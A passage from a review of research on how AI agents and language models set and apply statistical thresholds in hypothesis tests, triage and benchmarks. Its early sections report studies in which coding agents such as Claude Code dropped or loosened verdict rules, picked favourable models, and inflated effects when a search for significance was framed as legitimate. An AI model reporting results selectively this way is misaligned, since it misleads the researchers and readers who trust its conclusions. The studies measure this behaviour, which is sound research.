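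Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the runs with an instruction to choose, among defensible analyses, the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's "supported" verdicts rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, but its estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative went from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Codex's estimates also changed little, and its "supported" verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

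Under the neutral instruction, Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, and almost a fifth of the estimates were significantly negative. A typical run therefore already contained about ten results that would have looked like support if reported alone, so Claude Code did not need new estimates to change its verdict.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to Claude Code omitting the verdict rule, and only rarely to its loosening one. Twelve plans had no rule, up from 9, and only 2 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10. The agent loosened its standard in three runs. In one, it adopted a rule after seeing the results, counting how many of 18 estimates pointed in the predicted direction. In another, it had planned to rely on a combined index of the outcomes, but switched to a more lenient count after the index turned out not to be significant. In the third, it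 relaxed its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

Their counts also show how often runs with and without a written rule ended in "supported".

| Instruction | Plan contained a rule | Plan contained no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 |
| Favour the hypothesis | 6 to 8 of 8 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

These figures are ranges because the paper reports that "at least 10" of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. The increase in plans without a rule explains very little of the change. If runs with and without a rule had kept their original rates, the three additional plans without a rule would have added less than one "supported" verdict, not 16. At least six of the eight runs with a rule also reached "supported", so those agents must have written easier rules or stopped applying them. Agents with a written rule tended to reach cautious verdicts when nobody was pushing for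 a result, but the rule gave almost no protection under pressure.

Claude Code may just have been following instructions, and Alizadeh and colleagues don't interpret its behaviour as deliberate manipulation. Someone who receives only the conclusion would still be misled, because the instruction rather than the evidence determined it.

Codex responded differently. Three of its 20 plans now contained a rule, and the number of its runs with an either-or rule rose from one to five. None of its runs raised the cutoff to 0.10. An either-or rule nearly doubles a useless hypothesis's chance of passing, compared with a single planned test, even though the stated threshold is still 0.05.

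### Personas and support rates

Bertran and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on a larger scale, with 4,946 runs across three datasets and four models (two versions of Claude and two of Qwen, a Chinese model family). The datasets were the football records, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US election surveys on television news and political views. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate and required each agent to report a p-value for its main test. They told agents to base the verdict on the whole analysis, but did not specify how the p-value should determine it. Inconclusive evidence counted as "not supported".

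Each agent's prompt gave it one of five analyst personas, ranging from one who doubted the hypothesis to one strongly urged to find support for it. Between these extremes, the share of "supported" verdicts rose by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and by 66 points for the programming trial. An instruction to look for support made much more difference than a persona's belief or doubt about the hypothesis.

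Another model read the full record of every run and excluded runs with serious flaws, such as invented results or the wrong quantity. It excluded 23% of the neutral runs and 57% of the runs with the most insistent persona. The differences in support narrowed but remained, so some of the steered analyses were good enough to pass.

Bertran and colleagues also found that the agents told to seek support reported smaller p-values in the football and programming data. In Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration study, by contrast, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The results may differ because Alizadeh and colleagues counted every model an agent fitted, so choosing a favourable one affected only the verdict. Bertran and colleagues recorded each agent's main test, so the same kind of choice would also lower the p-value.

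### When a stated belief is enough

In Miao, Pritchard and Zou's *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents went further without being asked for a particular result. The researchers gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, four disputed questions: immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent received a short paragraph giving it a belief on one side of the dispute, along with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

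On the immigration question, agents with opposite beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average. Among 42 human teams, the difference between researchers who favoured immigration and those who opposed it was 0.028, so assigning agents a belief in a paragraph of text reproduced 72% of the human gap. Shuffling the data to remove any relationship still left a gap of 0.008.

The two groups of agents had results 5.7 standard errors apart on average, compared with 0.6 for the human groups. If the results were centred on zero, the two groups of agents would be at −2.85 and +2.85, and both would pass a 0.05 threshold with opposite conclusions, without either having to loosen the cutoff.

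The groups reported nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they tried more models. The gap widened again when each agent chose its final analysis. In one example, two agents obtained almost the same negative estimate from a simple model. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate, and added controls. Both responses are reasonable, but only the agent that didn't expect the estimate questioned it.

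Reviewers who saw only the reported analysis usually found no major error. An AI reviewer found none in 137 of 160 reports, and for 31 of 40 reports, most of the human reviewers who examined the report found none. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so this isn't strong evidence that each analysis was sound. They also saw only one of the 100 models, so they couldn't have detected that it had been selected from the rest.

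This seems to conflict with the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, who also gave the agents an anti-immigration belief. The average estimates did not change, and Claude Code's "supported" verdicts rose only from 2 to 5 of 20, which could be chance. But Miao and colleagues made every agent choose one result from 100, which gives a belief much more opportunity to affect the report. They also used an older model. An agent that must report everything it fitted probably has less room for this kind of bias, if the rule for the verdict is also fixed.

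### Asking for significance

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, summarise an experiment by Samuel Asher and colleagues, who gave two coding agents four published political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them misconduct. When Asher and colleagues presented the search for such results as legitimate scientific work, the agents tried many specifications and reported inflated effects. The inflation was greater for research designs that left more choices open.

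The agents therefore refused only when they recognised a request as improper. A researcher who sincerely believes that a search is legitimate could get the same inflated result.

In Balani and Panda's own experiment, a model described a fixed summary of statistical results instead of analyzing data itself. It also received an instruction about how to approach the results, and another model judged whether its description was correct. The researchers collected 480 responses. In one summary, the effect was real, with a p-value of about 10⁻²¹, which would pass the significance threshold in any field. None of 30 responses misdescribed this effect after a neutral instruction, but 29 of 30 wrongly cast doubt on it after an instruction to be extremely critical.

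Another summary came from a study too small to detect much. When instructed to look hard for significance, the model misdescribed the result in all 30 responses. In most of them, it correctly followed the significance cutoff and didn't claim an effect, but it then called the result a clean or credible null, which a study that small can't establish.

When the summary showed that something other than the treatment explained the apparent effect, none of the 120 responses got the facts wrong, whatever the instruction.

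### The cutoffs that researchers bring with them

Designers of these comparisons also have to decide what counts as support for a claim. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used agents to reanalyse 324 papers about 13 events, such as changes in the law, that affected some companies or investors but not others. The agents rebuilt the data and listed other ways a careful analyst might have tested each paper's main claim, 62,409 specifications in total.

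Gao and Xiao count a specification as supporting a claim if the estimate has the published sign and a two-sided p-value below 0.10. This is the one-star threshold in economics and twice the FDA's usual threshold of 0.05. Even so, on average only 25% of specifications supported the claim, while 68% had the published sign.

In their companion paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), the same two researchers assessed ten studies from a management journal and required p < 0.05. A specification with a p-value of 0.07 would therefore count as support in the other paper but not in this one. The choice of threshold probably matters little for the typical finance claim, whose median specification is only 0.70 standard errors from zero and fails either test.

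The cutoff works in the opposite direction for papers that claim there is no effect. Gao and Xiao count such a claim as reproduced if the p-value is 0.10 or higher, which was true of 12 of the 16 claims. Under this rule, a stricter alpha would make claims easier to confirm, and almost any of them would pass on a small or noisy dataset.

Miao and colleagues apply the 0.05 threshold to a new measure, the m-value. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed review. A published result's m-value is the share of these analyses that gave a result at least as extreme, doubled to allow for both directions. They pay special attention to results with an m-value below 0.05. If human teams had picked their analyses at random from the collection, 5% of their results would have fallen below that cutoff, but 13.5% did. The measure could help expose selective reporting, but its cutoff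 is the old convention applied to a different question. Wrongly suspecting an honest team and overlooking a selective one both do harm, and nothing suggests that a cutoff of 0.05 balances the two.

For quality control, Bertran and colleagues required their agents to report 95% confidence intervals and gave the auditing model a scoring guide that named a two-sided test at 0.05. The guide also asked for conclusions that rested on more than p < 0.05. In their plots, they converted the p-values to one-sided ones and drew a line at 0.05, so a result in the predicted direction with a two-sided p-value of 0.08 appears at 0.04, below the line.

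### How stable the number is

In the immigration study, agents kept returning to 0.05. Claude Code wrote it into its rules without an instruction specific to that agent, and agents rarely used 0.10 to decide a verdict, even under pressure. In a separate part of the study, the agents had to reproduce two tables of published coefficients. One coefficient had two stars in the original, although its z-statistic of 2.458 qualifies for only one under the table's legend. The agents never reproduced this misprint, even when they had the authors' code.

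That is good evidence that agents know the convention and can apply it to a single coefficient. It is weaker evidence that they chose 0.05 themselves, since they could search the web and were extending a published study that already used it. All these comparisons also come from fields where 0.05 or 0.10 is normal, so, like the questionnaires, they can't show whether an agent would use another cutoff elsewhere. Liu's forecasting agents had no published hypothesis to imitate and followed a "more likely than not" rule, so whether an agent considers 0.05 may depend on the kind of task.

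The way the number was applied varied much more, because a stated alpha leaves some choices open. One is which estimates to count, and by changing this Claude Code could reverse its verdicts with almost the same results. Another is how to calculate the p-value. In one of the ten management studies, 95% of the specifications that Gao and Xiao's agents considered valid kept the published sign, but only 3% were significant at 0.05. The decisive choice was to treat observations that received the treatment together as one group, where the original paper had used smaller groups.

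Gao and Xiao leave their agents less room for such choices. One agent fixes the method for calculating p-values before any agent estimates an alternative specification, and another checks the code. The system then uses the same formula to count the supporting results for every paper. Agents can't drop the verdict rule when the results are disappointing, although the researchers still choose a cutoff of 0.05 or 0.10.

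## What models do when no convention or cost is stated

The agents in the immigration study could take 0.05 from the published work they were extending. But in many tasks nobody supplies a threshold or says how bad each kind of error would be. A model that has to answer yes or no still needs a cutoff, and any cutoff implies how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. Researchers have started to calculate this ratio from models' decisions, mostly in medicine.

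### Recovering an error-cost ratio from decisions

Suppose a model has to say which patients should go to an emergency department. A miss is keeping home someone who needs emergency care, and a false alarm is sending in someone who doesn't. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and suppose a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. Sending the patient in then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and keeping them home has an expected cost of 5p. The two are equal when p is 1/6, so the model should send in everyone whose probability is above about 17%. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + r). (This is the earlier cost formula in another form, because p already includes the prior odds.)

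Researchers can also work out r from the model's decisions. They ask the model for each patient's probability, ask for the decision in a separate conversation so that neither answer influences the other, and look for the probability above which the model sends patients in. If the model gives five patients probabilities of 5%, 12%, 20%, 45% and 80% and sends in the last three, its cutoff is between 12% and 20%, so r is between 4 and about 7. Testing more patients narrows the range. Real decisions are noisier, so researchers usually fit a curve to the chance of sending a patient in at each probability and take the cutoff to be the point where that chance is one half.

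The estimate of r depends on the model's probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of an emergency for a group of patients when only 10% of them need emergency care, and it sends in everyone at or above 30%. The method gives an r of about 2.3, but in that group the model is sending in nine patients who don't need emergency care for every one who does, which makes sense only if r is at least 9.

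Asking a model for its error-cost ratio is easier than inferring it from the model's decisions, but the answers aren't reliable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred the costs implied by models' decisions in four diagnosis tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They also asked the models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, what costs they would use. All the models struggled to describe the costs that explained their own decisions.

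These models could also defer instead of giving a diagnosis. If deferring costs half as much as a false alarm, and a miss still costs five times as much as a false alarm, the best policy is to diagnose the disease when its probability is above 50%, rule it out below 10% and defer in between. This resembles Levi's advice to suspend judgement when the evidence is insufficient, except that here the costs determine how much evidence is enough.

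### The health tool that caught 48% of emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that can suggest how urgently someone should see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 short patient descriptions written by clinicians, running each 16 times with changes to details such as the patient's race and sex. For 64 of the responses, physicians had agreed that the patient needed an emergency department. Only 31 of these responses (48%) recommended one, and the rest told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

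That figure comes from two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one response the tool noted that rising carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, but said the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. It missed no emergencies in 128 other responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. A high cutoff could produce this pattern, because textbook emergencies have probabilities near 100%, but so could a misunderstanding of asthma.

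Yamin, Kelly and colleagues argued in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) that much of the problem was the cutoff. They gave the same patient descriptions to six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, at three levels of reasoning. Each model estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, answered yes or no when asked whether the patient should seek it. The researchers did not tell the models how to weigh the errors.

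In a random pair of one emergency and one other case, the models gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and wrongly sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to emergency care. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and wrongly sent about 10% of the other patients.

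The tool reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits. A lower cutoff alone would not normally do this, since it brings more false alarms too. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that, even at the same false-alarm rate, the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. The tool may not have applied a single cutoff consistently.

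The comparison is also imperfect because the tool had to choose among four levels of urgency, including a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, while Yamin and colleagues asked only for a yes or no. They could not query the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, and OpenAI has not disclosed that version's instructions.

### Default ratios, and how far instructions moved them

Yamin and colleagues estimated each model's default ratio from a larger set of 1,248 cases. Every default put moderately to strongly more weight on avoiding misses. The ratio differed considerably between models and changed when the same model used more or less reasoning. For a given model and reasoning level, a single cutoff generally explained 80% to 100% of decisions. A hospital that upgraded the model or changed its reasoning setting could therefore get a different cutoff without knowing.

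A model whose ratio favours avoiding misses can still miss many emergencies. The larger set also counts as emergencies many cases in which physicians thought the patient might be able to wait a day or two. By that definition, GPT-5-mini caught only 42% of emergencies and sent in 8% of the other patients. Those rates look like a strong preference for saving hospital resources, but the model favoured avoiding misses when judged by its own probabilities. This could happen if GPT-5-mini gives low probabilities to cases that physicians count as emergencies, and Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

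They then stated the ratio in the prompt, using seven values that ranged from a miss being 100 times as bad as a false alarm to a false alarm being 100 times as bad as a miss.

| Models | Change in the recovered ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at every reasoning level | Close to the stated ratio over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Close to the stated ratio over most of the range |
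| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with little or no reasoning | Barely moved, and stayed high |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at every reasoning level | Moved in the right direction, but less than requested, especially at the extremes |

Results were similar when the models were given the cutoff itself, such as 9%, instead of a ratio of ten to one. Yamin and colleagues did not test why the Claude models moved less. The models may resist the more extreme instructions. If a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss, the right decision would be to keep home a patient with a 90% chance of needing emergency care, and a developer might well have trained a model not to do that.

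### What carries over to hypothesis tests

In medical triage, the model recommends what a patient should do, and both errors have obvious consequences. Testing a hypothesis is a different task, so a ratio that favours avoiding misses in triage can't be used to infer how much evidence the same model needs before it calls a hypothesis supported.

When a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the triage model should act at a probability of 17%. Liu's forecasting agents reported a signal when they thought it more likely than not, a cutoff of 50%. Scientific conventions often set the cutoff higher. The 0.05 threshold corresponds to a K of 4.8 in a trial with 80% power, so at even prior odds it means claiming an effect only when its probability is above 83%.

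The method can also be applied to scientific studies. A researcher could show a model a study's results, ask for the probability that the effect is real, and ask in a separate conversation whether the study supports the hypothesis. Separating the questions matters because Liu's agents gave both answers in one run, and at least one agent seems to have adjusted its probabilities to match its verdicts. Stating the costs might also work in science, but it may not work equally well for every model.

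### The same cutoff stated in three ways

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) compared models' stated and actual cutoffs in three settings, one of them scientific. Nine models had to decide whether to screen patients for chronic kidney disease, whether to vote out a player in Werewolf (a game in which players try to identify hidden werewolves), and which of two versions of a social science survey experiment to carry forward. In the last task, the unknown was whether people who saw version A would give a higher average answer than people who saw version B. Each setting had 500 cases.

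They stated each cutoff in three equivalent ways. For a 20% cutoff in the kidney task, they told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, told it that a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. They did the same for cutoffs of 5%, 10% and 33.3%, then estimated the probability at which each model actually changed its decision.

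Smolin and Wilder compared the cutoffs of three models in detail. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the stated cutoffs, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B, the smallest. The weaker models also used different cutoffs for the three equivalent instructions, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that reluctance to bet could be reasonable caution about losses. Still, a weak model may decide the same case differently when told that misses are costly than when given the equivalent probability.

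These results support asking a model for a single probability, at least if the model is strong. Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about every case and used the answers to estimate one underlying degree of belief. For the best models, the answer to the plain probability question predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined did.

They also asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about the same case several times, and asked for the probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two runs can therefore apply the same cutoff and reach opposite verdicts because their reasoning led to different probabilities. A researcher who sees a model's verdict change between runs should check the probabilities before concluding that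 its cutoff is unstable.

The survey task is the closest this study gets to research, but it is quite different from a significance test because the models chose which version to pursue, not whether the evidence supported a claim. A 5% cutoff here is extremely lenient, since the model should pursue version A if there is at least a 5% chance that A is better, whereas an alpha of 0.05 is fairly strict. All the stated cutoffs were below 50%, so Smolin and Wilder tested only cases where a miss was worse than a false alarm.

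### Small models that ignored the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that some models hardly respond to a stated threshold. Moon used a scoring rule for factual questions that gives 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong answer, and t points for abstaining. A model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and t by abstaining, so it should answer only if p is above t. Raising t should therefore never make it abstain less often.

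Moon tested 12 versions of four openly available model families, all small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule, plus a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

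The extra line changed the models' behaviour greatly, but the value of the threshold t made almost no difference. With the scoring rule alone, the models abstained slightly less as t rose. On average, a model abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of questions, which can't happen if it compares a fixed probability with t. For one version, the figure was 40%.

The 93% figure would be reasonable if the models' confidence in nearly all their answers was below 50%, but their answers were better than that. When Moon adjusted the models' confidence to match how often they were right and applied the threshold in code outside the model, the combined system answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

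This outside threshold necessarily responded to t, but it didn't always improve results. When Moon adjusted the confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the system scored worse at t = 0.75 than it would have by never answering.

The models failed even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so poor self-knowledge wasn't the only problem. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold perfectly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two judged their own answers, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstentions by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

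Moon's models are much weaker than most of those in the triage study, which probably explains much of the difference. The smallest models in the triage study also ignored stated ratios when they couldn't reason first. Stronger models do better on the scoring rule but don't follow it well. Moon notes that when the researchers who proposed the rule tested four frontier models, the models abstained more as t rose, but all four scored lower than always abstaining would at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9.

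A large change in a model's behavior after an instruction about strictness doesn't show that the model applied the stated number. Liu's sentence about a 5% level made the forecasting agents far stricter, but Liu tried only that level. Repeating the experiment with 1% and 10% would show whether the agents responded to the number or just to the mention of a significance test.

### Training models to follow costs and notice missing ones

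Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tried to fix these failures by training. They started with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and built decision problems from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, education and equipment failure. When they asked for short answers, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability the model stated in the same reply.

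The models also changed their probabilities when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence was the same. This complicates recovering a ratio, because the probability comes from a conversation that doesn't mention costs. If the stakes raise a model's probability when it makes the decision, the recovered ratio will overstate the weight the model gives to misses.

The training examples kept each model's original probability and showed the decision that followed from it. In one problem, offering unnecessary support to a student costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should help if the chance of dropping out is above about 9%. If the model had estimated that chance at 15%, the example would keep the 15% and choose to help. The training aimed to make decisions consistent with probabilities, so it did nothing to correct a wrong probability.

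The training worked best when the examples spelled out the calculation. Afterwards, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves on fewer than 2% of problems with familiar wording. Training on short answers transferred well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the costs, such as an insurance policy instead of a bet. On problems with entirely unfamiliar kinds of description, three of the models trained on the full calculation did worse than their untrained versions did when told to reason step by step.

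Yamin and colleagues also trained the models to identify missing costs. In half of the test problems, they removed one or both costs and added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about how long the intervention takes. Before training, models giving short answers correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of problems. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of problems and the other five models in at least 93%.

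Models that learned to spot missing costs and make decisions at the same time became worse at the decisions. Yamin and colleagues therefore used one trained copy to check for missing costs and another to decide only the problems that were complete. For five of the six models, the two copies together handled 88% to 99% of all problems correctly.

A model trained this way could decline to give a verdict until someone states how bad each kind of error would be, a behaviour not covered by the four patterns in the first section. That may be sensible in hospital triage, where staff can supply this information, but it would often be impractical in research, because most studies never include it. Wilholt's argument for shared standards suggests that the model could instead use the field's usual threshold and tell the reader so. The triage paper by Yamin and colleagues similarly recommends that a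 system ask for priorities or apply a default that it states openly.

### Research areas without a settled threshold

A model can fall back on a field's threshold only if the field has one, and the evaluation of AI systems is a young field with few settled standards. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) says that acceptable thresholds for many metrics "are still being determined".

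Researchers in this area often invent their own thresholds for how big an effect must be, but borrow thresholds for error rates from older fields. For example, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 language models used as judges of other models' output change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. It counted a loss of agreement as practically meaningful only if it exceeded 2 percentage points, and set aside results from any judge that agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on identical prompts. It also used 95% confidence intervals and 80% power, which are conventions from the older fields.

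Bellibatlu and colleagues report that they chose the 90% requirement after a pilot in which a judge's self-agreement of 86.4% had hidden the effect they were looking for. They set two of their four accuracy thresholds after the accuracy results were visible, so they don't treat those two as proper tests. Dropping the 90% requirement would have reduced the largest effect from 18.1 to 15.8 percentage points, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. But researchers in a new field have more freedom to choose a threshold after seeing the data, because readers have no usual number to compare it with.

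Moon's study shows why a separate threshold for effect size is useful. Moon tested whether models respond to a stated threshold, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 0.05, and set in advance how large a response had to be to count. The small models scored 0.04 out of 1, which was significantly above zero (p < 0.001) but far below the 0.30 that Moon required for a clear "yes". With only a significance test, Moon would have had to report that the small models respond to thresholds, which is true but misleading.

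In AI safety, researchers often want to show that something does not happen, which makes a threshold harder to set. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the required evidence should increase with how severe and irreversible a failure would be, a view close to Rudner's. Navaie mentions that aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but doesn't recommend that number for AI because nobody has the failure statistics to support it.

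Such a target would also be hard to check. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion. These figures assume the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which Navaie doubts for advanced models.

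Navaie checked ten alignment papers for independent verification and found that none had it. The paper gave a 95% confidence interval for the share that did, with an upper limit of 27.8%, even though it argues against a universal number. These few papers suggest that human researchers carry the old conventions into new areas, but they are not a survey of the field.

It appears that no one has measured whether language models do the same. No study found so far has given models AI evaluation results without stating a threshold and recorded how much evidence they required.

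The nearest evidence comes from models used as judges. A model that rates a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 has to decide where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, with no convention to follow. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when they repeated the instructions exactly, but only 79.2% of the time when they reworded them. This is consistent with the model having no stable cutoff, although rating a summary isn't the same as weighing evidence for a hypothesis.

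A direct test could have a model compare two AI systems. Suppose system A answers 81% of questions correctly and system B answers 80%, each on its own random sample, and the field has agreed that differences under 2 percentage points don't matter. With 1,000 questions each, the p-value is about 0.57 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5 points, so the data are inconclusive. With 100,000 questions each, the result is significant at more than five sigma, but the interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 points, so the difference is real but too small to matter. A model that defaults to a 0.05 threshold would report no difference in the smaller study and report that A is better in the larger one.

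## Thresholds built into benchmarks, training and working tools

In many systems, a developer has already put a significance threshold into the code that scores the model's answers, the rewards that train it or the software that runs its tests, so the model doesn't have to choose one.

### Scoring calls at three levels

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the seven stages of a real analysis of fruit-fly behaviour, from tracking flies in video to the final statistics. In the last stage, the agents had to decide whether switching on particular neurons with light changed how long a walking fly's leg stays on the ground. They compared ten genetic lines of flies with a control group, in a slow and a fast phase.

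The prompt specified the statistical test, what counted as one sample, and three thresholds: 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. Each line required six calls of "significant" or "not significant", and an agent earned credit for a line only if all six matched those of a scientist on the team. A mismatch did not count against the agent if its p-value was within 10% of the scientist's, so the agent could report 0.052 where the scientist had 0.048.

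When the agents did this stage alone, those running on Claude Opus 4.6 got every line right in all six attempts. Those running on GPT-5.4 averaged 73% or 93%, depending on the software around the model. Models can evidently apply a stated threshold, but this test doesn't show which one they would choose. In an early version, the prompt didn't define a sample, and the agents pooled the flies in different ways, some of them valid. The p-value therefore depended on a choice the prompt left open, even though the threshold was stated.

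The scoring also gives more weight to 0.05 than to the stricter levels. An attempt earns a partial pass if it gets every call right at 0.05 but misses some at the stricter levels, and it fails if it does the reverse. The scoring treats false positives and false negatives alike. When agents ran the whole pipeline themselves, they found 1 of 48 significant lines across 12 attempts and got 23% to 47% of all lines right. These figures imply that about four of the ten lines had a significant effect, so an agent that always answered "not significant" would have scored about 60%.

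### Training a model on verdicts at 0.05

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to carry out hypothesis tests. Real analyses with verified answers are scarce, so they had a language model write 8,642 simulated studies. Each includes a program that generates the data, runs a suitable test and records the p-value and the verdict at 0.05 as the answer key. Some of the simulated effects are zero, some are medium-sized, and some are borderline, tuned so that significance is uncertain.

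The models first imitated 3,851 worked solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Miao and colleagues had already discarded solutions with the wrong verdict, and those whose p-value fell on the wrong side of 0.05 or was more than ten times too large or too small. The models then learned by trial and error, with this reward:

reward = 0.9 × closeness of the p-value + 0.1 × (1 if the verdict matches the key, otherwise 0).

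To measure closeness, the scoring program converts both p-values to distances from zero in standard errors. If the distances differ by d, the closeness is e^(−d). An answer without code or a readable verdict gets no credit.

If the answer key gives p = 0.04, the right verdict is to reject the null hypothesis. A model that reports 0.06 and doesn't reject scores 0.76. A model that reports 0.02 and rejects scores 0.79, although 0.02 is further from the key on this scale. The formula also caps values at five standard errors. The genome-wide threshold in genetics is 5.45, so a result that passes it gets the same reward as one that narrowly fails.

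Miao and colleagues tested the models on P-Bench, their collection of 425 real analyses from economics, biology and medicine. They counted a p-value as correct if it was within half a standard error of the answer key.

| Model | Easy tasks: verdict right | Easy tasks: verdict and p-value right | Hard tasks: verdict right | Hard tasks: verdict and p-value right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion model before training | 79% | 41% | 52% | 24% |
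| The same model after training | 87% | 64% | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 65% | 58% | 31% |

Guessing would get about half the verdicts right, so 58% on the hard tasks is a poor score. GPT-5.4 came close to the right p-value only about half as often as it reached the right verdict. Much of the improvement from training came from fewer operational failures rather than better statistical judgement. In single attempts by the 7-billion-parameter model, training cut operational failures from 185 to 36 of 425 and wrong-method failures from 50 to 29.

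Because the level is 0.05 in every task, a model that always compares p with 0.05 earns as much reward as one that reads the level from its instructions, so the rewards can't show which of these the model learned. Nine-tenths of the reward doesn't involve the cutoff, and the ability to pick a test and calculate its p-value should be useful in any field. The other tenth pushes the model towards 0.05, and the borderline tasks give it many examples in which a small change in the data reverses the verdict.

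To teach the skill, a developer could state a different significance level in each task and change the answer key to match. A p-value of 0.03 would then mean rejecting the null hypothesis in one task but not in another, and a model with a fixed cutoff would lose reward. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't cover choosing a threshold or correcting for multiple tests. P-Bench applies 0.05 to its economics tasks as well, although economists often put a star beside results at 0.10.

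### Accumulating evidence towards a fixed level

An alternative is to let the model run the tests but use a formula to decide whether the hypothesis is supported. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a system, POPPER, that does this in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. Given a hypothesis, such as that a gene regulates an immune signal, one agent proposes a measurable consequence and a second agent tests it on existing data and reports a p-value. The agents repeat this until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out.

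POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. In the system's worked example, the e-value is 1/(2√p). The program multiplies the e-values and declares the hypothesis supported when the product reaches 1/alpha. Huang and colleagues set alpha at 0.1, so the product has to reach 10. If there is no effect, the chance of that is at most 10%, however many tests the agents run and whenever they stop.

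In the example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a molecule that immune cells use to signal. The first test gave p = 1, so the product was 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but judging by the final product, the program counted it as p = 1, which halved the product. The fourth gave p = 0.00047, which raised the product to 30.8, well above 10.

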